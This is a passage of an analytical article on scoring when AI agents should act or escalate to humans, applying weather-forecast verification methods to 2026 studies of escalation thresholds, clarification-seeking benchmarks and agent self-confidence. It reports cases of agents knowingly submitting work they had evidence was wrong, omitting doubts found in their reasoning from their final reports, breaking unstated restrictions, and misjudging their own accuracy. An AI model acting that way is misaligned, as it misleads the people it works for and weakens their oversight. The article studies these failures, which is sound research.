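The penalties add up across boundaries. If a damaging error occurs and the agent gave no sign of doubt, its penalty is 0.50 + 2.25 + 8.00 = 10.75. The penalty is 8.00 if it asked when it should have stopped, and 2.75 if it stopped the task over a minor error. A company would probably want a lower threshold for notes than the town has for its causeway, because a note takes very little effort to write or read.

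Each severity level must include all the worse ones. Suppose an agent sees a 9% chance of a minor error, 9% of a serious one and 9% of a damaging one, and the threshold for a note is 10%. If the agent compares each chance with the threshold separately, it writes no note, although the chance that something is wrong is 27%. Taggart and Wilke found that the UK Met Office's published risk matrix appears to use separate levels like these, though they think forecasters may avoid the problem in practice.

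The two papers differ on whether thresholds should vary by level. The 2022 paper advises against it for public warnings, because the middle level can get skipped. If the thresholds are 90% for the lower level and 10% for the upper one, and the chances of reaching them are 84% and 16%, the best choice is either no warning or the highest one. Taggart and Wilke allow different thresholds by having the forecaster assess each level separately and then issue the highest one that qualifies. An agent that goes straight from raising no concern to stopping work completely might surprise its users, but this makes sense if the worst error is serious enough.

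### The dispute over equitable scores

FIRM needs someone to estimate costs. Many meteorologists have preferred scores that seem to avoid this, particularly equitable scores, which give every constant or random forecast the same expected score. The Peirce score is equitable. The best-known equitable score for three or more categories is probably the Gerrity score, which reduces to the Peirce score for two categories.

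Supporters argue that forecasters should get no credit for always predicting the most common category, and Gilbert criticized Finley's percentages for giving such credit. They also say other scores encourage forecasters to predict near-normal conditions too often. Their third argument is about SEEPS, a rainfall score that researchers now also use to test AI weather models. Relabeling a share of the "light rain" forecasts as "heavy" after seeing the results can improve the score only if light rain followed those forecasts less often than it occurs in general.

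Taggart and colleagues give four reasons against using equitable scores for warnings:

- Misses and false alarms rarely cost users the same, but these scores treat forecasting too high and too low alike.
- The reward for catching a rare event is so large that it pays to warn at a very small chance.
- With three categories, the rule for the best forecast is already too complicated to explain to the public.
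- The scores use the base rate of the period being scored, which forecasters have to keep re-estimating. They might begin the year by warning above 5% and end it by warning above 2%.

Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, show how strongly the base rate can affect a forecast. They imagine a weather system that brings the same 65% chance of rain to nine places that differ only in climate. Under SEEPS, the best forecast is "heavy" where it rains on 40% of days or fewer and "dry" where it rains on 70% or more, so a reader would have to know the local climate to understand the forecast. Under a FIRM score with equal penalties, the best forecast varies much less from place to place.

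Taggart and Loveday also answer the supporters' arguments. Some constant forecasts are better calibrated than others, so a score that treats them all alike measures discrimination rather than skill. In a simulation, the forecasts that were best under equitable scores predicted extreme categories too often, forecasts based on the average predicted them too rarely, and neither kind reliably matched what happened. A score that resists relabeling after the event may still encourage odd forecasts before it.

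Taggart and Loveday prove that, for yes/no forecasts, a score with FIRM's penalties is equitable exactly when its threshold equals the base rate. An equitable score such as the Peirce score therefore also makes an assumption about how bad an error is relative to an escalation. In the running example, it treats an error as 20 times as bad. A company should not use the Peirce score to set a threshold unless that ratio matches its own.

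### Heatwave warnings

Loveday and Carroll (2024), in *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*, applied FIRM to four seasons of heatwave forecasts for Australia's 90 forecast districts, using three categories: no warning, severe and extreme. They gave the boundary between no warning and severe a weight of 2, and the boundary between severe and extreme a weight of 1, because the decision to warn at all mattered most. The Bureau had specified that misses and false alarms count equally, which means a threshold of 50%.

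Nationally, the forecasts scored better than never warning only up to two days ahead, although the Bureau issues warnings up to three days ahead. At lead times of one day or more, most of the penalty came from forecasting too much heat. Of the heatwaves forecast two days ahead, 42% were no longer in the forecast on the day itself. Loveday and Carroll suggest that this bias may come from a mismatch between the temperature maps used to calibrate the forecasts and those used to calculate the heat index. They also show how to correct it statistically.

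The comparison with never warning depends on penalising misses and false alarms equally, a surprising choice for the natural hazard that kills the most people in Australia. If a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm, the probability threshold for warning would fall to 25% and a forecaster who never warned would score worse. The three-day warnings might then be worth issuing, even with their present bias.

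## Language models choosing whether to act or escalate

A company that knows what errors and reviews cost can calculate the right threshold for escalation. Many people who set up an agent never state those costs, so its language model uses its own threshold. In April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured that threshold for eight models and estimated how far each model misjudged its own accuracy. Testing whether a model can pick out its own mistakes requires a different method.

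### Two turns and a stated accuracy

The four main tasks came from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. In the first turn of a conversation, each model read a case and made its prediction. In the second turn, it saw that prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

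A model may seldom escalate because it is willing to take risks or because it thinks it is usually right. To separate these explanations, the researchers told the model how accurate its prediction was likely to be. They trained a decision tree, a simple statistical model that splits cases by their features, and added one of its findings to each case. For a loan, the finding might be that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. If the model takes that figure as its chance of being right, its escalation rates at different figures show how low that chance must be before it escalates. When the researchers left the finding out, the model had to rely on its own estimate. They sampled 250 cases per condition, or 50 when the model reasoned at length first.

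### Thresholds that nobody set

Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but from very different starting points. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. The last two columns below translate that accuracy into the chance of error at the threshold and, through the cost-loss rule, into the costs that would justify it:

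| Model | Accuracy at the threshold | Chance of error | Implied cost of one error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 47% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 44% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 19% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 15% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 9% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 8% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none | none |

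A threshold over 100% means the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. No costs could justify that, because escalating a prediction that is certain to be right prevents no loss.

A model's size doesn't predict its threshold for acting. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates much less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced nano with mini to get better predictions would also be replacing a model that usually escalates at 80% accuracy with one that usually acts. Neither behavior is wrong in itself, because nobody had told the models how serious an error would be.

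A single threshold per model is also a simplification. Some of the escalation curves rise where they should fall. Results from a fifth task, in which models predicted people's choices in dilemmas about self-driving cars, suggest that the threshold also depends on the subject. Qwen3.5-9B was right 61% of the time on this task, which is above its usual threshold, so it should have escalated fewer than half the cases, but it escalated 68%. A threshold measured on loans may therefore not hold for medical questions.

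### What the models assume about their own accuracy

The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate without the decision tree's finding. They looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same rate. Averaged over the tasks, these self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' actual average accuracies were all between 75% and 80%. Models were overconfident in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

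GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but its errors in individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on Wikipedia comments. These errors largely cancel in the average, as they would for a forecaster who overstates the chance of rain all winter and understates it all summer. Qwen3.5-9B's errors were more consistent, ranging from 2 points too low to 41 too high, with nearly all of them too high. Lowering all its estimates could correct much of this, as with the Tampere rain forecasts. GPT-5-mini would need a separate correction for each kind of case.

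Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold for acting. Suppose an error is four times as bad as an escalation, so the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If it overestimates this probability by 20 points, it will act when it is only 55% likely to be right, and the expected loss will be 1.8 times that of escalating.

The self-estimates are less certain than the thresholds because they also assume that removing the finding changes only the model's belief about its accuracy. A model might also escalate more because the case now looks incomplete. Where a model's escalation rate hardly varies with accuracy, a little noise in the rate also causes a large error in the self-estimate. With 250 cases and an escalation rate near 50%, the rate's standard error is about 3 percentage points. If escalation falls by one point for every two points of accuracy, the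 standard error in self-estimated accuracy is about 6 points.

### Telling the model what an error costs

The next experiments set a cost ratio of 4 and counted a decision as correct if the model escalated below 75% accuracy and went ahead above it. The researchers tried stating the ratio in the prompt, letting the model reason for longer, and doing both:

| Correct decisions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
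|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen gained almost nothing from extra reasoning alone or from stated costs alone. Extra reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the stated costs had little effect without the extra reasoning. GPT-5-mini benefited from each change separately, perhaps because it does some reasoning even at its lowest setting.

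These percentages have the same weakness as Finley's. One of two fixed policies, always escalating or always going ahead, must be correct at least half the time, and could do considerably better if most cases lie on the same side of 75%. Qwen's baseline of 62% may therefore reflect little judgment. Percent correct also counts a wrong choice in a near tie the same as a serious mistake. At 74% accuracy, going ahead has an expected cost of 1.04 escalations against 1 for escalating, so the choice barely matters. At 50%, the expected cost of going ahead is 2. Average cost would be a better score here, and the cost ratio it requires is already fixed.

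The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeded 1. They trained it on three of the tasks with six cost ratios from 2 to 50, then tested it on all four tasks with three ways of wording the costs. The model made the correct decision every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. It did just as well on the film task, which was not in the training data.

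But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the score fell to about 84% on the two tasks they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At most cost ratios this does not change the decision. At a ratio of 50, for example, the model should escalate unless it is at least 98% sure, so 75% and 85% both lead it to escalate. At a ratio of 4 the threshold is 75%, so the invented figures nearly always favored going ahead, and only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct. The training taught the model to apply the cost-loss rule to a probability that someone else supplies, which an agent in use seldom has.

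### The accuracy of a group and the error in a case

In all these experiments, the correct decision depends on the model's accuracy on a group of similar cases, not on whether its prediction in the case at hand was right. The test can therefore penalize a model for recognizing its own errors.

Take 1,000 loan applications from a group in which the model is right 90% of the time. At a cost ratio of 4, the correct policy is to go ahead with all of them. Suppose one model does so and another escalates exactly the 100 predictions that are wrong:

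| | Goes ahead every time | Escalates only its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by the group rule | 100% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 0 | 1 |
| False detection rate | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost, in escalations | 400 | 100 |

The second model costs a quarter as much but gets the lower score. In a group with 60% accuracy, where the rule is to escalate everything, a model that escalated only its 400 errors would also save money, but it would be marked correct only 40% of the time.

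A model can follow the group rule perfectly using only the base rate for each kind of task. The experiments therefore measure a model's threshold and the bias in its self-estimate, but not how well it separates errors from correct answers within a group (its d′).

Each case in the records has a prediction, a human decision and a choice to escalate, which is enough to fill in a four-cell table. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju have published their data, so anyone could count how often a model escalated its wrong predictions and how often it escalated its right ones within the same group. If the two rates were equal, the model's choices to escalate would show no ability to pick out the individual predictions that were wrong.

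### Paired tasks with and without a gap

A benchmark can fill the four cells directly if its designers decide for every task whether the agent needs help. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) pairs data-science tasks that have complete instructions with versions that leave out one essential fact. In 51 pairs the missing fact was which column to predict. For example, one original task asked the agent to predict the number of bicycle rentals, which was in a column called "count". The altered version renamed that column "val_1", added a decoy called "val_2" with the same distribution of values, and asked the agent to predict the "value". In another 61 pairs the missing fact was how the predictions would be scored.

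Before building its model, the agent could look through the data and ask one question. A question on the altered version is a hit, and a question on the complete version is a false alarm. The team tried an open prompt, which merely allowed a question, and a strict one, which told the agent to ask only if it could not settle the matter from the materials and warned that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. For the missing column, the results were:

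| | Open: hit rate | Open: false detection rate | Open: Peirce | Strict: hit rate | Strict: false detection rate | Strict: Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
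| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

GPT-5.4 behaves almost exactly as signal detection theory predicts for a change of threshold. The strict prompt reduced both its false alarms and its hits, while d′ barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.3. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that prompts generally work this way, changing how readily agents ask without making them reliably better at noticing gaps. Their figures for Gemini 3 Flash don't fit that conclusion, because its false detection rate fell from 0.88 to 0.02 with almost no loss of hits, and d′ rose from 0.9 to 3.8.

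Under the open prompt, the agent probably asked questions even when it did not suspect a gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about complete tasks with a named column, 88% of its questions concerned matters of taste. An agent has many reasons to ask when questions carry no penalty, and the penalty removed most of the reasons unrelated to a gap. Anyone who scores an agent's questions as forecasts should therefore penalize questions or discard those unrelated to a gap.

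The paper's summary score does not show all of this. It is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and one minus the false detection rate, so it is zero for an agent that always asks or never asks. An agent that decided by coin toss would score 0.50. GPT-5.4 scores 0.51 and 0.49 under the two prompts, which looks like guessing, but its Peirce score of 0.29 is clearly better than chance.

When the scoring method was missing, the agents did much worse. Under the strict prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification on about 70% of the altered tasks and none of the complete ones. The other four agents asked on at most about 16% of the altered tasks, and GPT-5.4 never asked. But when GPT-5.4 had no chance to ask, it pursued the intended objective in 72% of altered tasks, perhaps because many kinds of prediction have a customary score. Not asking therefore always counts as a miss if the event is defined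 as missing information, but is usually correct if the event is defined as a wrong plan. The two definitions nearly agree when the column is missing instead, because GPT-5.4 chose the intended column only 27% of the time.

Stoisser and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning in runs where no questions were possible. In 64% of the runs with a missing column, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted that the target was unclear. It never told the user in its final answer that the choice was open to correction, and no model did so in more than 4% of runs. In Murphy's terms this is a failure of consistency, because the agent's report omits a doubt found in its reasoning. When the scoring method was missing, no model explicitly noted the gap even in its reasoning, so this inconsistency did not arise.

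The design fixes the base rate of gaps at 50%, which makes the false alarm ratio lower than it would be if gaps were rarer. GPT-5.4's ratio under the strict prompt is about 0.1, but it would be about 0.7 if only 5% of tasks had a gap. The hit rates and false detection rates are also imprecise, because with 51 tasks an observed false detection rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

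A base rate of 50% also inflates F1 for agents that ask constantly. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments, an online shop and a household. The prompt asked each agent to rate numerically its confidence in the next action and its doubt about whether the request was complete, and the agent asked for clarification when the doubt passed a threshold. In the household, this raised F1 by 73% over a prompt that asked for confidence alone, averaged across five models. An agent that always asks has an F1 of 0.67 at this base rate. If the 73% compares the averages, the simpler prompt scored at most 0.58, so always asking would have beaten it. A separate rating for doubt still makes sense, because low confidence can come from a hard task or an incomplete request, and asking the user helps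 only with the second.

### Gaps that appear during the work

In Ambig-DS, the agent must ask before it starts modeling. Most gaps in HiL-Bench become apparent later, after the agent has looked through a database or codebase. Trinh and colleagues checked this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of each database task, with no way to explore. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore.

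HiL-Bench gives no false detection rate, but it covers more models. Across coding and database tasks together:

| | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Tasks solved in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.61 | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 21% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 9% |
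| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 7% |

GPT-5.5 uncovered twice as many gaps as GPT-5.4 with the same false alarm ratio. Lowering the threshold for asking would normally raise that ratio, so GPT-5.5 probably also recognizes gaps better. The false alarm ratios are somewhat too high for every model because the language model that stands in for the human rejects some relevant questions, about 9% in a check against human judgments.

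An agent that noticed a gap did not always ask about it. In the database tasks, the team classed some failures as pursuing the wrong goal or knowingly submitting bad work. In 40% of those failures, Claude Opus 4.6 had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it, even though it could have asked for help.

### Newer models and different software

Several of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were old by April 2026. Mixtral 8x7B dates from December 2023 and Llama 3.3 from December 2024, and the two GPT-5 models are small versions from August 2025. So the thresholds in the paper's table are a poor guide to the agents that companies now use.

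Trinh and colleagues' HiL-Bench leaderboard of December 2026 lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. The figures appear to be the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so newer models are best compared with older ones using leaderboard figures alone. Even so, the improvement is large. Agents can hardly ever solve these tasks without filling every gap, so the best models must now do that at least once in three attempts on most tasks. The figures do not measure how many needless questions the models ask, and an agent could reach 80% by asking about everything.

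Other recent tests suggest that models still miss many gaps when nothing encourages them to ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, on incomplete versions of 48 office and programming tasks. The agents asked a question in 32% of runs when the goal was missing, and in 5% when a restriction was missing, such as which files were off limits. These figures are upper limits on the hit rate, because any request for information counted, even one unrelated to the gap.

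When instructions left out a restriction, agents made errors that a user could easily overlook. They finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, and broke the unstated rule every time they finished. Whether they missed a needed escalation each time they didn't ask is debatable, because an agent can't reasonably ask about every rule that might exist, though it can ask before opening a file of passwords.

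Huang and colleagues also ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its tool calls. Agents asked in 27% of incomplete tasks in NullClaw, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of incomplete tasks in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw.

Gemini 3 Flash varied even more between studies. In *Ambig-DS*, it asked for clarification in about 96% of tasks with a missing column under the strict prompt. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), it never asked in 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information, while GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. These results suggest that escalation behavior is a property of the combination of model, harness, instructions and task at least as much as of the model alone, to which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju attribute it.

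Instructions can greatly change how a model and harness behave together. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on HiL-Bench tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. With the default instructions, it asked 0.5 questions per attempt and solved 7% of the tasks. When told that it must ask or it would fail, it asked 4.7 questions per attempt and solved 53%. Similar wording raised the share solved by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, only to 12%. That model responded better when the team forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. A company that copies another's instructions therefore can't expect the same hit rate, and a change of model or harness calls for a new measurement.

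### Setting the threshold from reviewed cases

A company can set the threshold itself instead of leaving it to the model. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, describe a system in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of answers that passed different score thresholds. A statistical test then rules out every threshold not shown to keep the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit. The company uses the remaining threshold that releases the most work. For a single threshold and a limit of 5%, 59 reviewed answers without an error would be enough for 95% confidence, but comparing many thresholds requires more.

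On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24% as expert judgments accumulated. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well below the 5% limit, so the method was still sending people more answers for review than the limit required. Simpler rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

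The guarantee covers the share of unflagged cases that are wrong, and that share depends on the base rate. In the running example it is 20 / 920, or 2.2%, well within the limit. For an agent that never flagged anything, it would be 5%. If the agent in the example moved to the workload where 20% of tasks need correction, the share would rise to 9.5% with no change in the agent's judgment, and the company would have to review a new sample.

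Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoid that separate exercise in *Careful Judge* by updating both the AI's predictions and the threshold as human verdicts arrive. On four datasets, their system needed 25% to 81% fewer human judgments than the alternatives they tested. But it treats every human verdict as correct, so an office whose reviewers disagree would first have to decide what counts as an error.

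## How well agents predict their own success in Princeton's reliability tests

An escalation threshold is useful only if an agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes measurements of this for 15 agents, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. An update since April 2026 added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models date from March 2024 to May 2026.

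### A question after the work is done

The agents take two tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and handles requests from a simulated customer, such as changing a flight. It succeeds if the booking database ends in the right state. The Princeton team uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the tracker's τ-bench accuracies are all multiples of 1/78, which suggests three runs of the 26 tasks.

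When an agent finishes a task, it reviews the full record of its work and rates its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. The prompt lists factors to consider, including whether the agent ran into errors and whether the task was ambiguous. If the reply contains no usable number, the software estimates one from the errors in the run. Rabanser and colleagues chose to ask agents for ratings because companies that use commercial models usually can't see a model's internal signals.

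The tracker turns the ratings into three columns, all with higher values as better:

- Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error.
- AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.
- Brier is 1 minus the Brier score.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. Suppose two successful runs have confidences of 95 and 80, and two failed runs have 90 and 60. The successful run has the higher confidence in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

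The tracker also has a summary column for "predictability", which simply repeats the Brier column.

### Agents on which the columns disagree

The next table shows figures for seven agents from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, converted back to the usual form, in which lower calibration errors and Brier scores are better. The last column adds a skill score relative to each agent's overall failure rate, calculated from the rounded figures.

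| GAIA | Failure rate | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21% | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.27 | −0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
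| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.51 | −3.5 |

The two Gemini Flash models differ most clearly. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a poor Brier score but one of the best AUROCs, because it ranks its answers fairly well though its confidences are far too high. The reliability term of the Brier score is at least the square of the calibration error, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The model's calibration error of 0.37 therefore implies a reliability term of at least 0.14. Recalibrating its confidences would remove that term, lowering its Brier score to 0.22 or less and raising its skill to at least 0.10.

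Gemini 3.5 Flash has a much better Brier score, mainly because it fails less often. An agent that claimed 100% confidence every time would have a calibration error and a Brier score both equal to its failure rate. For Gemini 3.5 Flash that rate is 0.21, and its actual figures are 0.21 and 0.20. On τ-bench, Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google implies a failure rate of 0.19 and figures of 0.19 and 0.18. The agent apparently claims near-certainty almost every time. (The paper's formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties, which would put an agent that always gave the same number at 0. The software probably counts ties as half, as is usual, since this agent still scores above 0.5.)

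GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same AUROC but Brier scores of 0.22 and 0.16. One agent fails two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, but the Brier score's uncertainty term is almost the same for both, so the base rate explains little of the gap. Most of it probably comes from a difference in reliability, which an engineer could correct.

Claude 3 Haiku does worse than an agent that always says 50%, which would score 0.25. Its AUROC of 0.73 still means its ratings contain some information about which answers are wrong. On τ-bench its AUROC was 0.41, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A value below 0.5 would mean it tended to be more confident when it failed, but with only 16 successes in 78 runs the standard error is at least 0.08, so the result is compatible with guessing.

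Of the 15 agents tested on GAIA, only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 have clearly positive skill. GPT-5.2 is near zero. The other 12 are negative, which means that using each agent's overall accuracy as the forecast for every task would have been better than using its own confidence scores. Yet 12 of the 15 have an AUROC above 0.7, so most of these agents need their confidence scores recalibrated more than they need to rank tasks better.

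### Newer models

If newer models knew themselves better, all three measures should have improved from one version to the next. The τ-bench figures for OpenAI's models are from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | Test | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.16 |
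| | GAIA | 0.19 → 0.12 | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.22 → 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 0.23 → 0.17 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.22 → 0.17 |
| | GAIA | 0.29 → 0.21 | 0.75 → 0.72 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 0.40 → 0.19 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.18 |
| | GAIA | 0.37 → 0.21 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | GAIA | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.16 → 0.27 |

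Only GPT-5.5 on τ-bench improved on all three measures, and its gain in AUROC is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The fall for Gemini Flash on GAIA is about three standard errors, even if each task counts only once.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. They suggest that developers may have trained for better calibration. The Gemini models' calibration may instead have improved because they succeeded more often, even though they also stated higher confidence. If these agents were overconfident at every confidence level, their average stated confidence equals their accuracy plus their calibration error. On GAIA, that average would have risen from about 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to nearly 100% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while accuracy rose from 47%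 to 79%.

By contrast, the paper describes Claude Opus 4.7 as the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. The same arithmetic puts its average confidence at about 49%, compared with an accuracy of 73%. An agent like that would escalate a lot of correct work to people. It did better on τ-bench, where the tracker's averages over both tests imply that it was somewhat better calibrated than Opus 4.5, with about the same AUROC.

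### Agents with different base rates

Brier scores are harder to compare between agents than between weather forecasters in the same city. Those forecasters all predict the same rainy days, but agents attempting the same tasks can fail at different rates, which affects their scores. Comparing them is like comparing a forecaster in a desert with one on a rainy coast, except that an agent is partly responsible for how often it fails.

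Agent D fails 10% of the time and always states a 10% chance of failure. Agent E fails half the time, but it can sort its tasks. It states an 18% chance of failure for one half and 82% for the other, and both figures are right:

| | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.15 |
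| Tracker's Brier column | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.41 |

D gets a better Brier score than E, even though it has no information about which tasks will fail. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of raw accuracy, and write that the Brier score rewards an agent only if its confidences are both well calibrated and well ranked. D is a counterexample to both claims. The tracker's predictability column would rank D above E and every real agent on GAIA.

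The skill score corrects that ranking by comparing each agent with its own base rate, but the score still varies with that rate, as it did for Agent B. Suppose E became more accurate and failed only 10% of the time, while still giving the high label to 82% of its failures and 18% of its successes. Even with its labels corrected for the new failure rate, its skill score would be 0.20, less than half its previous value. Its AUROC would remain 0.82 because E would still separate failures from successes as well as before.

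An agent's AUROC can fall when the agent improves, because its remaining failures may be harder to notice. Before the update, agents failed every GAIA task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. An agent that can't open a file has an obvious reason to doubt its answer. Repairing the component removes some of these easily predicted failures, so AUROC can fall even if the agent judges the remaining tasks exactly as before. A lower AUROC in a newer model version is therefore weak evidence that self-knowledge got worse.

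Mistakes in the answer key also change the base rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a Brier score of 0.44 on the original 50 airline tasks, compared with 72% and 0.22 on the 26 checked tasks. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

Brier scores would be directly comparable if several models forecast the same runs. Separate judge models could do this by reading an agent's record and estimating whether it succeeded, though their scores would measure how well a model judges another agent's work. The paper mentions such judges but rejects them for its own tests because they add cost and delay.

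A company can't choose between agents from these scores alone. Over 1,000 tasks, D makes 100 errors with no human review. If people review the 500 tasks that E rates as doubtful and correct every error among them, 90 errors still get through. E predicts its own failures far better, but most companies would rather use D and save the time spent on 500 reviews.

### Confidence that comes too late

An agent has to escalate before it does damage, but the tracker collects its confidence rating afterwards, when a τ-bench agent may already have canceled a booking or paid a refund. Like a late tornado warning, the rating also benefits from later evidence, such as the customer's replies, which Rabanser and colleagues suggest may help an agent judge whether it succeeded.

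Suppose two agents each pay 20 wrong refunds and report low confidence in all of them at the end. The first already had low confidence before paying, while the second's confidence fell only when the customers complained. Their figures could be identical in all three columns, but only the first agent could have prevented the losses by asking before it paid.

The ratings also don't show an agent's threshold for handing a task over. The agent can't hand the task over when it gives its rating, and the rating has no consequences. An agent that reports 40% confidence after finishing might still have gone ahead if it had reported the same confidence beforehand, as many of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested did.

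For some escalations, the event that matters is also different from the one the agents predict, which is task success. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller turns out to be the right person, so the task succeeds and high confidence in the result is justified, but the agent should still have stopped to check.

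A scorer needs an agent's confidence just before each hard-to-reverse action to find out whether the agent could have escalated in time. Rabanser and colleagues list this kind of early warning as an open problem. They propose looking beyond the agent's own reports to signs such as a sudden change in how often it calls its tools.

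## Confidence reported step by step during long tasks

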